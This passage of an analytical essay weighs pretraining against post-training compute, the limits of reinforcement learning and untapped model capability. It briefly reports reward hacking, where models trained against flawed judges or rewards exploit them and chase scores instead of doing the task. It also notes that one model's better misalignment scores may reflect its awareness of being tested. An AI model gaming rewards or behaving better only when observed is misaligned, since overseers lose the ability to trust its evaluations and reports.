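After counting the compute used for post-training, a tenfold gain falls to 9.9 times if post-training uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, 8.3 times if it uses 20% as much, and 5 times if it uses the same amount.

Growth in post-training compute also becomes much harder to sustain. A developer that raises post-training from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% uses a hundred times more compute for post-training, but only about twice as much in total. Another hundredfold increase would make the total about 50 times larger. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 to 2026 may therefore have been a one-time benefit of starting with very little post-training compute.

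Pretraining and post-training could use the same amount of compute and teach the model very different amounts. In pretraining, the model learns from every token it predicts, while a right-or-wrong reward gives it at most one bit of information for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. So using a lot of compute in post-training doesn't prove that the model learned a lot from it.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also blurring. Developers use compute to generate synthetic data, and Olmo's developers put synthetic reasoning examples into the last part of pretraining. If a reasoning model writes text that helps to pretrain its successor, some of the improvement in the successor's pretraining comes from earlier post-training. Any percentage split of progress between the two stages therefore depends partly on where such work is counted.

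### Where reinforcement learning runs into limits

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. A program can run tests on a piece of code, but it can't easily judge whether a research plan is promising or a legal argument is sound. Developers can train a model to judge such work, but heavy training against that judge tends to produce answers that exploit its mistakes.

Rewards can be faulty even where automatic checks exist. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and a mistake in just one can teach the model to chase scores instead of doing the task. Kaplan therefore worries about limits that apply only to pretraining, because companies might respond by applying even heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models.

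Kaplan also has some evidence that alignment training works better on a stronger base model. Anthropic post-trained four Claude models at about the same time and ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The models with larger and stronger bases did better, with scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

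Reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If each attempt had been a million-token agent project, the total would have been 5.3 trillion tokens, more than a third of what Llama 3 read in pretraining. A model also has to write its attempts one token at a time, while pretraining processes many tokens at once. Developers can use less compute by training on short tasks, but then the model's ability has to carry over to long ones.

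Gains from reasoning training don't always carry over, even between similar kinds of work. This may be why Epoch AI found that progress on WeirdML, a machine-learning test, did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Better pretraining could help across a wider range of tasks, because the model learns from text on almost every subject. It also improves what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

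### Do current models have a large unused reserve?

Models in mid-2024 clearly had a lot of untapped capability. OpenAI gained 22 more points with base models that predicted text no better than GPT-4o's, and much of GPT-4o's potential was probably already there when it was released. People disagree about whether the models of late 2026 have a similar amount of untapped capability.

Those who think today's models still have unused abilities point out that companies move on to the next model before anyone has fully explored the current one. People kept discovering new uses for GPT-3 long after its release, and in three years they will know much more about how to prompt, train and scaffold today's models. If no one can name an unused ability today, that is weak evidence that none exists, since few people could have said in 2023 what reasoning training would do for GPT-4.

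The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning has already unlocked much of the latent capability. Developers now spend enormous amounts on improving their models' performance, especially in programming, where it is profitable. This leaves less for an outsider to gain from a new prompt or scaffold, which fits the small differences between good scaffolds on most coding tests. The remaining programming failures also often look like poor understanding, which a scaffold can't easily fix.

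One way to test these positions would be to post-train a 2025 base model with the methods of late 2026. If the result came close to today's best models, the old model must have had a large reserve of untapped capability. For open-weight models, Ivanov's study comes closest to this test. Its estimate of 6.9 points a year at equal perplexity suggests that a typical base model could gain roughly that much from a year of later improvements, at least while post-training was growing quickly. That would be a considerable gain, but only about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

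The gap between OpenAI's loss and its capability scores might mean that the reserve is growing again. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. If OpenAI's base models have improved faster than its methods for using them, better post-training could bring another jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3. But the gap would also appear if the fall in loss reflected a quirk of the test data, or if the index failed to measure what the new models do better. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

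The size of the reserve probably varies a lot by task. It is likely to be small in programming, because developers have trained models heavily on it and can check the results. It could be much larger in work that is hard to check or brings in little money. For example, a model might organise a large software project well and still run a small shop badly, although both require planning and record-keeping. Developers also have good reasons not to train models on dangerous tasks, so a model with almost no reserve in programming could still have a large one in biology.
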